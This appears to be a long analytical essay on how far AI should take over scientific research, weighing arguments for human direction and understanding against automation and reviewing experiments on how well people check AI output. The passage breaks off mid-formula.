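In the February 2026 editorial *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, distinguishes between AI as an instrument, which extends what people can do and leaves them in control, and AI as a replacement, which removes them from the loop entirely. Shah is content for scientists to use AI to survey a literature, generate hypotheses and analyse huge datasets, provided they can still judge what to do with the output. The distinction is clear at the extremes but does not settle how to classify cases in between, such as HLER.

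Shah more usefully distinguishes doing science from producing it. A doctorate produces a dissertation, but it also trains someone to judge which questions matter. A system that produces only papers does not provide that training, however good the papers are.

Undark reports that Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute, wrote four conference papers with varying amounts of human help. Reviewers who did not know that an AI had written them accepted three. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, told Undark that the shared practice of science still differs from what happens in a computational system. If reviewers cannot see that difference in the papers, it must be in how people reach a result and what they learn while doing so.

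### Does checking make a person secondary?

Hosseini infers that people who verify an AI's work are secondary to it. This is false as a general rule, because a checker is secondary only when someone else makes the decisions. A journal editor writes none of the papers but decides what the journal publishes, and a supervisor may run none of the experiments but decides what the group works on.

Hosseini has co-written similar advice. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) suggests that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work, which is a senior human-in-the-loop job. Four months after the op-ed, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) advised scientists to treat a research agent (an AI system that plans and carries out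 research steps with little human direction) as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, much as Seto does. Someone can consistently oppose a tool and still advise the people who use it, but this advice presents verification as a way of exercising authority, whereas the op-ed presents it as a demotion.

The same advice contains a better version of the add-on argument. Resnik and colleagues consider a project in which the agent has done almost everything and no person has contributed enough to be an author. Someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. They call such late involvement less than ideal, and want people to be substantially involved from early on and at the crucial decisions. On this account, people become an add-on when they join after the important decisions have been made, whether or not their job is to verify.

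Editors also come in after the research is done, but they keep their authority because their rejections are final and most of them know the field from working in it. They can also ask authors to explain a choice. A scientist who checks an AI's work may be in as strong a position, in which case Hosseini's conclusion does not follow. It does follow for someone who has to approve many AI drafts on a short deadline and has never used the method in them.

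Making AI the checker also leaves open who decides. Suppose a journal refuses to consider any paper until an AI checker has passed it. People do all the research, but the AI has a veto over publication, and the company that built it gains influence over what counts as science. Hosseini fears this loss of control. Even a checker without a veto can do damage. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, note that an AI reviewing published articles could wrongly accuse a scientist of manipulating images. AI-in-the-loop research keeps people in charge only if they can overrule the checker without first having to prove their innocence.

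### What better AI would change

The case rests partly on faults that developers may reduce, such as invented references, ignored instructions and poor knowledge of ethics review in tools for writing ethics applications. Hosseini and Eisenman's committee paper cites a preliminary review of 42 such tools, in which only five could describe a review board's role, the research it reviews and the usual requirements for informed consent. If AI made fewer mistakes, overseeing it would also take less work.

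Branas and Levine's claim that machines fundamentally recycle what they were trained on already looks doubtful. Resnik and colleagues report in their paper on human values that the microbiologist José Penadés and collaborators asked Co-Scientist how a kind of mobile DNA could spread across bacterial species. Within two days, it gave the answer the team had confirmed by experiment but not yet published.

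A better AI system might explain its reasoning more clearly, or it might produce results that nobody can follow. Resnik and colleagues call such results "transcendent knowledge", and point out that AI has already designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. They favour limits that would keep science within human comprehension. They also note the objections that the world might forgo new medicines and sources of energy, and that companies and governments might ignore the rules.

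A finding is verified if it has passed an accepted check, and understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it. A drug that works in trials for reasons nobody can follow is verified but not understood. Patients would still want it, but whether it would count as a success for science depends on what science is for. The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* defines the fundamental goal of science as building models that predict what will happen in the real world, which gives AI a natural objective to optimise. This conflicts with Hosseini's view, because if prediction is all that matters, it makes no difference who does the predicting. To answer this, Hosseini needs to show more than that people have always done science. Hosseini also needs to claim that human understanding is one of the things science is for, which no improvement in AI would refute.

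Some of the narrower premises would still hold. An American biosafety committee must include at least two local people who are unconnected with the institution and represent the community around it. Even an AI that predicted their votes perfectly would not bear the risk that neighbours do. An ethics application written by an AI would still be poor evidence of what the researchers understand, and a student would still learn little from an experiment that an AI had designed, run and interpreted. The premise about human responsibility would also hold for as long as an AI cannot bear responsibility.

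These premises support having people do particular tasks, which is less than Hosseini asks for. They give no reason for people to do work whose only value is in the result, and people cannot do some of that work at all. Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford, searches for exploding stars in images from the ATLAS sky survey. Comparing one night's images by eye would take a year, and the explosions are visible for only a few days or weeks, so no one could do the search first and have an AI check it afterwards. Hosseini would presumably allow AI to do this search, since the Newsday article supports tools for important work that people cannot do alone. But Wehr and colleagues defend their autonomous laboratory for much the same reason, so the exception could become very large.

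Supporters of human-in-the-loop research can best reply by combining Seto's analogy with the appeal to speed. They can argue that a scientist who chooses the question and can stop the work is in charge of it, and that patients should not have to wait while the scientist does it by hand.

In their essay on AI agents, Hosseini and colleagues argue that today's senior researchers can take charge because they learned the foundations of research by doing the work manually. Under current guidelines, researchers should verify whatever AI gives them, but the next generation may not get the chance to learn the skills this requires. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that laboratories could choose not to fully automate some entry-level work, such as experiments to find out which proteins interact, so that trainees still learn to do it.

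## The case for assigning judgement task by task

A laboratory that keeps some experiments for its trainees and automates the rest uses both arrangements at once. Several authors think research should work this way, because neither arrangement suits a whole project. Natarajan and colleagues write that the problems suited to each are "typically not separated but nested". Automation works best on well-defined tasks, and people matter most when a task is still undefined or can't be defined. A field will therefore contain narrow tasks suited to human-in-the-loop systems within broader decisions that people should make with AI support.

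The main example used to argue for assigning judgement task by task comes from medicine. Whether two drugs interact is a fairly well understood question, so an AI system can answer it under human supervision. A general diagnosis is much harder to define, so a physician would make it with AI support.

Natarajan and colleagues also sort tasks from six domains into those to automate and those that call for collaboration. In medicine, they would automate the search for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and other patient data. For treatment, an AI would generate plans, and a physician would choose one and adapt it to the patient. In education, they would automate feedback on assignments but have teachers update the curriculum, using AI analyses of students' progress.

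Even the narrow tasks contain some judgement. An instructor must set the marking scheme before the AI can mark assignments, and also reviews the uncertain cases. Conversely, the physician chooses the treatment plan, but the AI writes the list of candidates, just as HLER writes the list of questions that its user picks from.

Because tasks nest within larger tasks, it is also unclear how finely to divide them. A hospital could divide a diagnosis into fifty narrow questions, let AI answer them all, and leave the physician to combine the answers. Anyone who objects needs a reason besides a task's vagueness to assign it to a human.

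### Drawing the line inside each stage

One possible reason to assign judgement task by task is that some tasks need knowledge that AI does not have. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) asks whether each task in social science could be written down as a set of rules, and how much it depends on knowledge that researchers cannot fully put into words. By these criteria, every stage of a project has some tasks that suit AI and some that need a researcher's judgement. For instance, an AI can write the code to compare a region that changed a policy with one that did not. The comparison is fair only if the two regions would have followed the same trend without the policy change, and the researcher has to judge that from knowledge of the case.

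Zhang would delegate synthesizing literature and running analyses to AI, but would let it only assist with research questions. Zhang would never delegate "field judgment", such as a sense of whether leading scholars find an angle interesting or tired.

This line depends on what AI does badly, so it has to move whenever AI overcomes one of its weaknesses. The evidence on what those weaknesses are is mixed. Zhang cites a study in which LLMs' ideas were rated more novel but less feasible than experts' ideas. Zhang argues that this novelty comes from recombining existing ideas, and that AI cannot yet think of a truly new mechanism. But Jaffe and Sherburn have already found a model that chooses experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts do.

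### A test that assumes AI is better

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. If people still have a reason to lead research under that assumption, better models will not remove that reason. The assumption covers only competence and leaves open whether AI will act on human values.

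Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. It supplies a working vaccine when asked for one. They think people should use its answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the work if the oracle disappeared, and someone would still have to decide what to ask it.

They conclude that an indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. Understanding means grasping how and why something works, well enough to explain, predict and contest claims about it. It is collective because no single person has to grasp everything, as long as people do so together. It is durable only if each generation of researchers passes the ability on to the next, so an archive of correct results is not enough.

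A community with this understanding can explain its claims and their limits, challenge and reject them, and continue its work without depending on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think heavy reliance on AI most readily erodes the last two abilities. People may follow an AI's explanation and still be unable to find a fault in it.

They give three reasons for valuing understanding. It is worth having for its own sake. It also lets people notice and correct failures, including those of AI systems, which may be accurate on familiar problems but wrong on new ones. Finally, a society needs understanding to contest what it acts on, and it cannot govern itself if it cannot do that. Proof that AI was reliable and shared human aims would weaken only the second reason.

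From this they derive a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** A task may go to AI only if scientists, as a community, can still explain the results, defend them and challenge them without its help, and will keep the skills this takes.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what findings mean. The public and its institutions have authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, and researchers have authority over the scientific process.

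Under the direction part, people keep two of the three kinds of judgement, about the question and about the meaning. The understanding part does not require people to check the correctness of every result themselves, but they must remain able to contest any result.

| Task | What AI may do | What people keep | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, gives reasons and can reject any suggestion | Direction |
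| Methods | Suggest methods and criticise the researchers' choice | Researchers adopt only a method they understand well enough to judge whether it fits | Understanding |
| Investigation | Carry out work that understanding does not depend on, such as screening papers | Researchers do the work that understanding comes from, and trainees work without AI until competent | Understanding |
| Validation | Rerun analyses, generate test cases, find and fix errors | Researchers understand the work under test and any fix that changes a result | Understanding |
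| Interpretation | Offer other readings, preferably after the researchers have formed their own | A named author makes the final judgement and answers for it | Both |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references openly | A reviewer known to the editor evaluates the central argument and answers for the recommendation | Both |

The investigation row varies most between fields. In a systematic review of a well-structured literature, Heidari and Mohseni think understanding comes mainly from the synthesis, so AI can find and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people studied is the method, and replacing it with AI would change the research. Data extraction seems to fall between the two. AI can copy the numbers, but choosing between a trial's intention-to-treat and per-protocol figures requires thinking about the review's question. Under the test,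 a person would probably make that choice.

Validation is the task scientists can delegate most, because rerunning an analysis does not by itself produce understanding. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) adds that scientists should specify the checks themselves, because deciding what counts as evidence of correctness is a scientific judgement, and leaving it to the system under test would be circular. An AI could then run a thousand tests of a simulation, but a person would decide which results would show that the simulation was wrong.

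### Can anyone enforce it?

Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a question or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on what others can check. A named person answers for each question and conclusion, and examinations, talks and replies to reviewers show whether that person understands the work. Heidari and Mohseni reserve rules about the order in which humans and AI work for settings such as supervised training, where a supervisor can watch. The table's entries are defaults that each field can adapt.

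The named person also needs the authority to reject what the AI proposes. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the workflow. The reviewer who objected to the rat figures lacked that authority.

HLER shows how the test differs from stricter rules. Branas and Levine would object that an AI wrote the list of questions, whereas Heidari and Mohseni would accept a researcher who could give good reasons for picking one. But that researcher would also have to defend the regression. They would fail the understanding part of the test if they approved the gender-gap paper without knowing that a fixed-effects model gets little information from people whose education never changes. The same workflow can therefore pass or fail depending on who approves the work.

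Heidari and Mohseni's own paper is a test case. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. Claude later suggested the wording of the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections. This is consistent with their rule for writing, which lets AI elaborate on an argument the authors have already worked out if they can defend every claim it adds. They also say that fields in which argument and prose are inseparable, such as philosophy, may reasonably restrict AI writing. A philosopher might argue that the same restriction should apply to their paper.

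A more serious difficulty is that the test applies to one use of AI at a time, while the loss it is meant to prevent builds up across a field. Suppose 200 laboratories use a technique and one hands it over to AI. The other 199 can still contest the results, so the delegation passes. Much the same is true for the next laboratory, and no single delegation clearly fails until few people can do the work. Heidari and Mohseni recognise that understanding may erode gradually, and say that the direction of change is what matters. But knowing the direction requires some measure of how much people in the field still understand.

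### Findings that nobody can explain yet

Heidari and Mohseni suggest measuring the gap between verified and understood findings. A finding counts as verified once its authors' own checks, an independent replication or a formal proof has confirmed it by methods the community accepts. It counts as understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They call a finding that is only verified "potential progress", though people may still use it.

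The gap could grow quickly. If AI verifies 1,000 findings a year in a field and people come to understand 100, the backlog after five years is 4,500. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing it:

- **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
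- **Building understanding.** Explaining a verified finding counts as research in its own right, and funders and institutions pay for it and give credit for it.
- **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

The second rule may matter most. A drug that works for unknown reasons does limited damage to understanding if everyone knows the reasons are unknown. But if ten later papers treat its mechanism as settled, readers will not be able to tell which conclusions anyone can defend.

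The labels depend on authors being honest about what they understand, or on others noticing when they are not. Heidari and Mohseni would rely on questions from reviewers and colleagues, but a fluent author could answer with an AI's explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a stricter standard, which the AI researcher Donald Michie set out in 1988. Under it, what a machine has learned must improve people's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone. In an experiment that King cites, people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once given the definition a program had learned. A field could test explanations of its AI-found results in the same way, by checking whether they help scientists make correct predictions they could not make before.

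Heidari and Mohseni allow one exception to the understanding part of the test, for urgent research. If a faster result would save many lives, a team could delegate investigation and interpretation wholly to AI, though people would still have to direct the research. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the affected public or its legitimate representatives must agree through a democratic process, the researchers must disclose what they skipped, and the results must be given priority for later explanation.

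### Lives lost to slower science

The urgent track is part of their answer to the objection that people will die waiting for human-led research. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, funders would need a strong reason to pay for slower work.

Their main reply is that the framework governs what scientists record as understood, and doesn't stop anyone using a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still use lithium without one. Patients could likewise receive a drug found by AI once trials had shown that it worked, with the drug labelled as not yet understood.

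This reply works for finished treatments, but the defaults in the table also apply to the research that comes before them. Suppose a treatment would save 12,000 lives a year, but it arrives a month later because researchers need time to understand a method and interpret the results. That delay would mean 1,000 more deaths. The urgent track would remove the delay only for exceptional cases, so patients with an ordinary disease would have to wait, and a democratic decision takes time as well. The delay matters little where clinical trials take years anyway, and most where an automated laboratory could run the next experiment within minutes.

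Heidari and Mohseni also reply that people who use something nobody understands lose the ability to anticipate and correct its consequences. Their own examples weaken this point, since medicine used anaesthesia for a long time without understanding how it worked. They admit that some cost remains, because money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. Their case rests on the value of understanding, so someone who cares only about health outcomes has little reason to accept it.

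### Scientists already depend on one another

A biologist may rely on a statistician's model without understanding it, and science could hardly work without this kind of reliance. Some philosophers see no reason to treat reliance on AI differently.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, draws on a widely held view that scientific collaboration requires trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If nobody understands how an AI system reaches its results, there may be no such agent to trust for that part of the work. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, responds with the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it if tests have established its reliability for the purpose and trustworthy researchers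 carried out those tests properly.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a biologist relies on a statistician, somebody in the community still understands the model and can answer questions about it. When no human understands an AI's output, the gap in understanding extends to the whole community. They say that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding.

This counters the claim that the two kinds of dependence are the same, but it does not show that relying on AlphaFold 2 is a mistake. Heidari and Mohseni do not need to show that, because their own category of verified findings allows people to use results they cannot explain. They therefore disagree with Ortmann less than it seems.

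Ortmann's conditions even support part of their test. The CASP assessments, for example, compare predicted protein structures with experimental structures that are not yet public. Such a test convinces people only if some of them can judge whether the comparison is fair. If a community delegated the testing too, it would no longer have the trustworthy researchers Ortmann requires, so even an account based on reliability needs people to keep some skills.

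### If an AI knew what people value

The last objection is that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and an AI that understood everyone's values might choose better.

Heidari and Mohseni grant that it might, and welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and proposes research agendas. But they deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. Citing the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they argue that communities settle what matters by deliberating. They compare this with an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who take part.

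Kitcher's account of "well-ordered science" offers weak support here. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his ideal procedure. People with different preferences revise them in the light of new information and one another's wishes. Experts estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the group votes. But Kitcher does not require anyone to hold these meetings, only that science's priorities match what the procedure would have produced. A perfect AI could set such priorities without consulting anybody. Keren (2013) also argues, in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, that Kitcher's arguments fail to justify the ideal.

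The reply therefore depends on the election analogy. The analogy is persuasive for large public decisions, such as how to divide spending between cancer and dementia, because people can reasonably want a say as well as a good outcome. It is less persuasive for the thousands of smaller choices within a programme, and Heidari and Mohseni let people delegate many of the routine ones. It also gives little support to current practice, in which a small panel often decides, and an AI that consulted the public might be closer to an election than the panel is.

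The remaining requirement is that people set the standards, endorse proposals for reasons they can state, and keep the power to refuse. This is stricter than HLER's gates, but an AI could still write most of the agenda.

### Graded autonomy

Other researchers would hand over much more to machines because they see delay as harmful. In *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026) argue that problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance call for about ten times as many hypothesis-driven experiments, which people cannot manage alone. They propose "graded autonomy", in which machines act independently where data are plentiful and the risks are low, and people oversee the interpretation elsewhere. Materials science and molecular biology might become almost fully automated because their experiments are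 fast, while medicine and the social sciences would stay under closer human control.

They also describe research as a set of nested cycles. A field's large cycle of inquiry, driven by human curiosity and needs, supplies questions to smaller cycles of hypothesis and experiment. One option they describe is for people to maintain the large cycle while AI runs the small ones independently. People could still step in with new ideas, reinterpretations or ethical limits.

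To decide how far automation should go, Zenil and colleagues compare the times that people, machines and hybrid teams need for a cycle of research:

T<sub>H+M</sub> = T<sub>H</sub> + T<sub>M</sub> + C<sub>int</sub>

Here T<sub>H</sub> is human time, T<sub>M</sub> is machine time and C<sub>int</sub> is the cost of interaction, including the effort people spend interpreting the AI's results. They ask when the hybrid is faster than either party alone. If T<sub>H</sub> and T<sub>M</sub> are the times each party would need to do the whole job, the hybrid is never faster, because a sum of positive times is longer than any one of them. The comparison makes sense only if T<sub>H</sub> and T<sub>M</sub> are the times each party needs for its share of the job.

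Suppose a person would need 100 hours for a task alone and an AI would need 10. If the person works for 6 hours, the AI works for 5, and their interaction takes 2, together they need 13 hours, which is much faster than the person alone but slower than the AI alone. As AI speeds up, almost any human involvement will make the work slower than full automation. The argument for keeping people involved then has to be that they make the results better, safer or easier to understand.

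King, who co-authored that paper and led the work on the yeast-gene Robot Scientist, gives a fuller rule for assigning tasks to people, AI or mixed teams. The choice should depend on demonstrated competence, available information, risk and accountability, rather than on assumptions about what each ought to do. A laboratory might let AI choose routine experiments but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible ones. King wants this oversight to change with the evidence, because requiring human approval for every action may slow research without making it more reliable.

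King uses chess to warn against permanently dividing judgement between people and AI. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people and programs played as teams. The person's strategic judgement helped while the programs were imperfect, but it can become useless or harmful once the program is strong enough. King also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. When the AI was better than the people, human involvement often reduced performance.

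King's rule and Heidari and Mohseni's test would often divide today's work in similar ways, since people are still better at some of the tasks that both leave to them. But they would assign interpretation differently once AI does it better. King would give the most weight to whichever party had proved most reliable, and says that a scientist should not override a well-validated machine conclusion because it conflicts with intuition. Heidari and Mohseni would keep the final judgement with a named person, even if that person was more likely to be wrong. They accept some loss of accuracy so that people can still explain and contest scientific findings.

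## How well people check AI output in controlled studies

The worse people are at checking an AI's work, the more accuracy science loses by giving them the final say. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but many used tasks far from science, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Data extraction for systematic reviews is an exception, where a team compared human-verified AI output with the work of people alone during real research.

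### Data extraction in six reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI-assisted and human-only data extraction within six systematic reviews already under way. In one group, 2023 and 2024 versions of the LLM Claude extracted the data and a human reviewer verified them. In the other, people did all the work. The adjudicators did not know which method had produced which answer. The comparison covered 63 studies and 9,341 items of data.

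The AI-assisted method got 9.0 per cent of the items wrong and the human-only method 11.0 per cent. Major errors affected 2.5 and 2.7 per cent of items. Expressed per 1,000, the results are:

| | AI, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 items | 90 | 110 |
| Major errors per 1,000 items | 25 | 27 |
| Data missed per 1,000 there to find | 106 | 135 |
| Wrong entries per 1,000 entries made | 8 | 11 |

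The last two rows come from the recall and precision of each method. Almost everything entered on the form was correct, and the AI-assisted group did better mainly because it left less out.

Chance would not easily explain the difference of 20 errors per 1,000, but it could easily explain the difference of two major errors per 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for major errors, 22 to 28 and 24 to 31 per 1,000, overlap heavily. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, and items from the same paper, read by the same person, are not.

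AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If the average saving were similar, a review of 100 studies would take about 68 fewer hours. Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently, but a smaller test, *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, also found that AI saved time. Extraction by AI with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people.

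The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports the same error rates and time saving as the journal version, but it gives the precision of the AI-assisted method as 98.9 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent in the journal. It also concludes that an LLM "can improve accuracy", whereas the journal version says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative. The journal's weaker conclusion fits the evidence better, because the rates of major errors differed so little.

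All these error rates depend on the reference standard, which the preprint calls "enhanced human data extraction". The two methods agreed on 77.2 per cent of items and disagreed on about 2,130. Blinded adjudicators are well placed to judge which method was right when the two disagree, but they are less likely to find an error that appears in both extractions, such as a per-protocol figure copied when the review needed the intention-to-treat one.

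The standard also depends partly on opinion. The two methods disagreed on 22.8 per cent of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0 per cent, so the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers for at least 2.8 per cent of items, or about 260. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that assessing agreement and classifying errors required subjective judgement.

### What did the verifier add?

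Gartlehner and colleagues compared two complete workflows. They did not include a group that used Claude's output unchecked, so their results do not show how many of Claude's errors the verifiers caught.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, give a rough idea of how many errors such verifiers start with. They ran three LLMs from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment and left the output uncorrected. Claude 3 Sonnet, the most accurate, made errors in about 76 of every 1,000 background items, such as who took part, and in 193 of every 1,000 outcome items, such as how many patients died. If Claude's output in the six reviews had 193 errors per 1,000 items, the verifiers removed more than half, leaving 90. If it had 76, they removed none on balance. The two teams used different papers, models and definitions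 of an error, so the verifiers' actual effect could lie anywhere in this range.

Most of the errors Oami and colleagues found were missing or incorrect data, and the models seldom made anything up. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise reports that LLMs extracting data for meta-analyses were precise but left out key information. So verifiers mostly need to notice what is missing. In the six reviews, missed data were still the most common error after verification, but people working alone missed even more.

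These LLMs are two or three years old, and current ones are much more capable. An AI-assisted team would probably make fewer errors today, while there is no obvious reason for people working alone to have improved. It is less clear whether verifiers would still catch the same share of the AI's errors.

### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggestion, for example that a company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (indirect ones along its supply chain) were 533, "according to the AI". Participants marked the suggestion as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating errors that LLMs had made with such tables, so they knew exactly which errors people missed.

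Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions affect later checking. The other seven counted towards the score, and four of those were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half could also earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth.

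Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, only modestly better than the 57 per cent they would have scored by rejecting all seven without looking at the tables.

Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of values that were in the right place but did not fit the definitions shown on the screen. In one table the AI's suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

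The errors that broke a definition most resemble the per-protocol problem in clinical trials, and they may make up a growing share of errors as AI improves. Suppose a model makes 80 copying errors and 20 definition errors, and people catch 77 per cent of the copying errors and 31 per cent of the definition errors. They catch 68 of the 100. If a better model makes only 10 copying errors and the same 20 definition errors, they catch 14 of 30, or 46 per cent. The finished data contain 16 errors instead of 32, but the human check contributes much less.

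Beck and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant typing a correction. AIDE and the British planning software also let users accept an answer with a click but require them to type to change it. In the experiment, however, the typing requirement also led people to reject fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

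Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task held them back, although the bonus may have been too small. If difficulty was the problem, paying or urging checkers to be careful would do little to help them catch errors they do not know how to recognise.

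Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may therefore be poor judges of their own systems. But sceptics had an advantage in this test because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. They also rejected more correct suggestions, which would lower their accuracy more with an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

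The experiment measures how well people detect errors, which is not quite the same as automation bias. Beck and colleagues say they were unable to include a group that read the tables without suggestions, so the experiment can't show that the suggestions misled people. Someone who does not understand the definitions might have picked the same wrong value without a suggestion.

### Experts doing their own work

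Scientists know their subject and care about the answer, so they may check AI output better than crowdworkers do. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found some support for this when they tried to explain why experiments disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies they collected found the bias and four did not.

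Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited crowdworkers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant training but gave them an unfamiliar task, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Three tested experts on a task from their own work and found much weaker bias. These counts are approximate, since they add up to ten, not nine. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the measured bias comes from participants who have no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

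Counting studies in this way is weak evidence. Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small study can miss a real effect. The groups also differed in task as well as expertise, since most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the fall but did not prevent it, so expertise can't be a reliable protection, even for people doing their own job.

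A scientist checking a number that an AI extracted from a paper can usually tell from the paper whether it is right, which is an advantage over a radiologist. Ziadeh and Knoche note that when an AI highlights a passage or part of an image, people can look at it and judge for themselves. But searching is tiring, and tired people may look only at what the AI highlighted.

A more accurate AI may also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less closely and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes this experiment.

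*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to writing a paper. Participants with relevant expertise each received an abstract written by either an AI or a person, and prepared it for an imaginary conference. Half of them knew which kind they had. Other experts then accepted or rejected the prepared abstracts.

Authors who did not know the source changed the AI's abstracts less than the human-written ones and found them more readable. Authors who knew the source edited both to a similar extent. Reviewers' decisions did not depend on the source. Hazra and colleagues did not plant errors, so the study does not measure how many people missed, and the AI's abstracts may simply have needed less work. Still, the results suggest that readable prose discourages changes, which matters for a system such as HLER, whose user has to judge a long, fluent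 paper before approving it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 350 crowdworkers label texts for which several answers were plausible, a common task in social science. Workers who saw an LLM's suggestions were no faster than the others but reported more confidence. Systematic reviews, where AI saved 41 minutes, may differ because they involve more searching. An AI can spare a reviewer much of the search through a long paper, but someone who labels a short text has to read it anyway.

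### Compared with the better of the two

People who check an AI's answers can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. An experiment can detect this only if it measures people alone, AI alone and the two together. In the meta-analysis that King cites, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

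They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an average gain of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

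In one team's experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy. People working alone scored 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers scored 69 per cent, still below the AI alone. In a bird identification task, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

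A simple model shows why it gets harder to improve on a good AI. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *r* the share of its errors that a checker puts right, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. The accuracy of the two together is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

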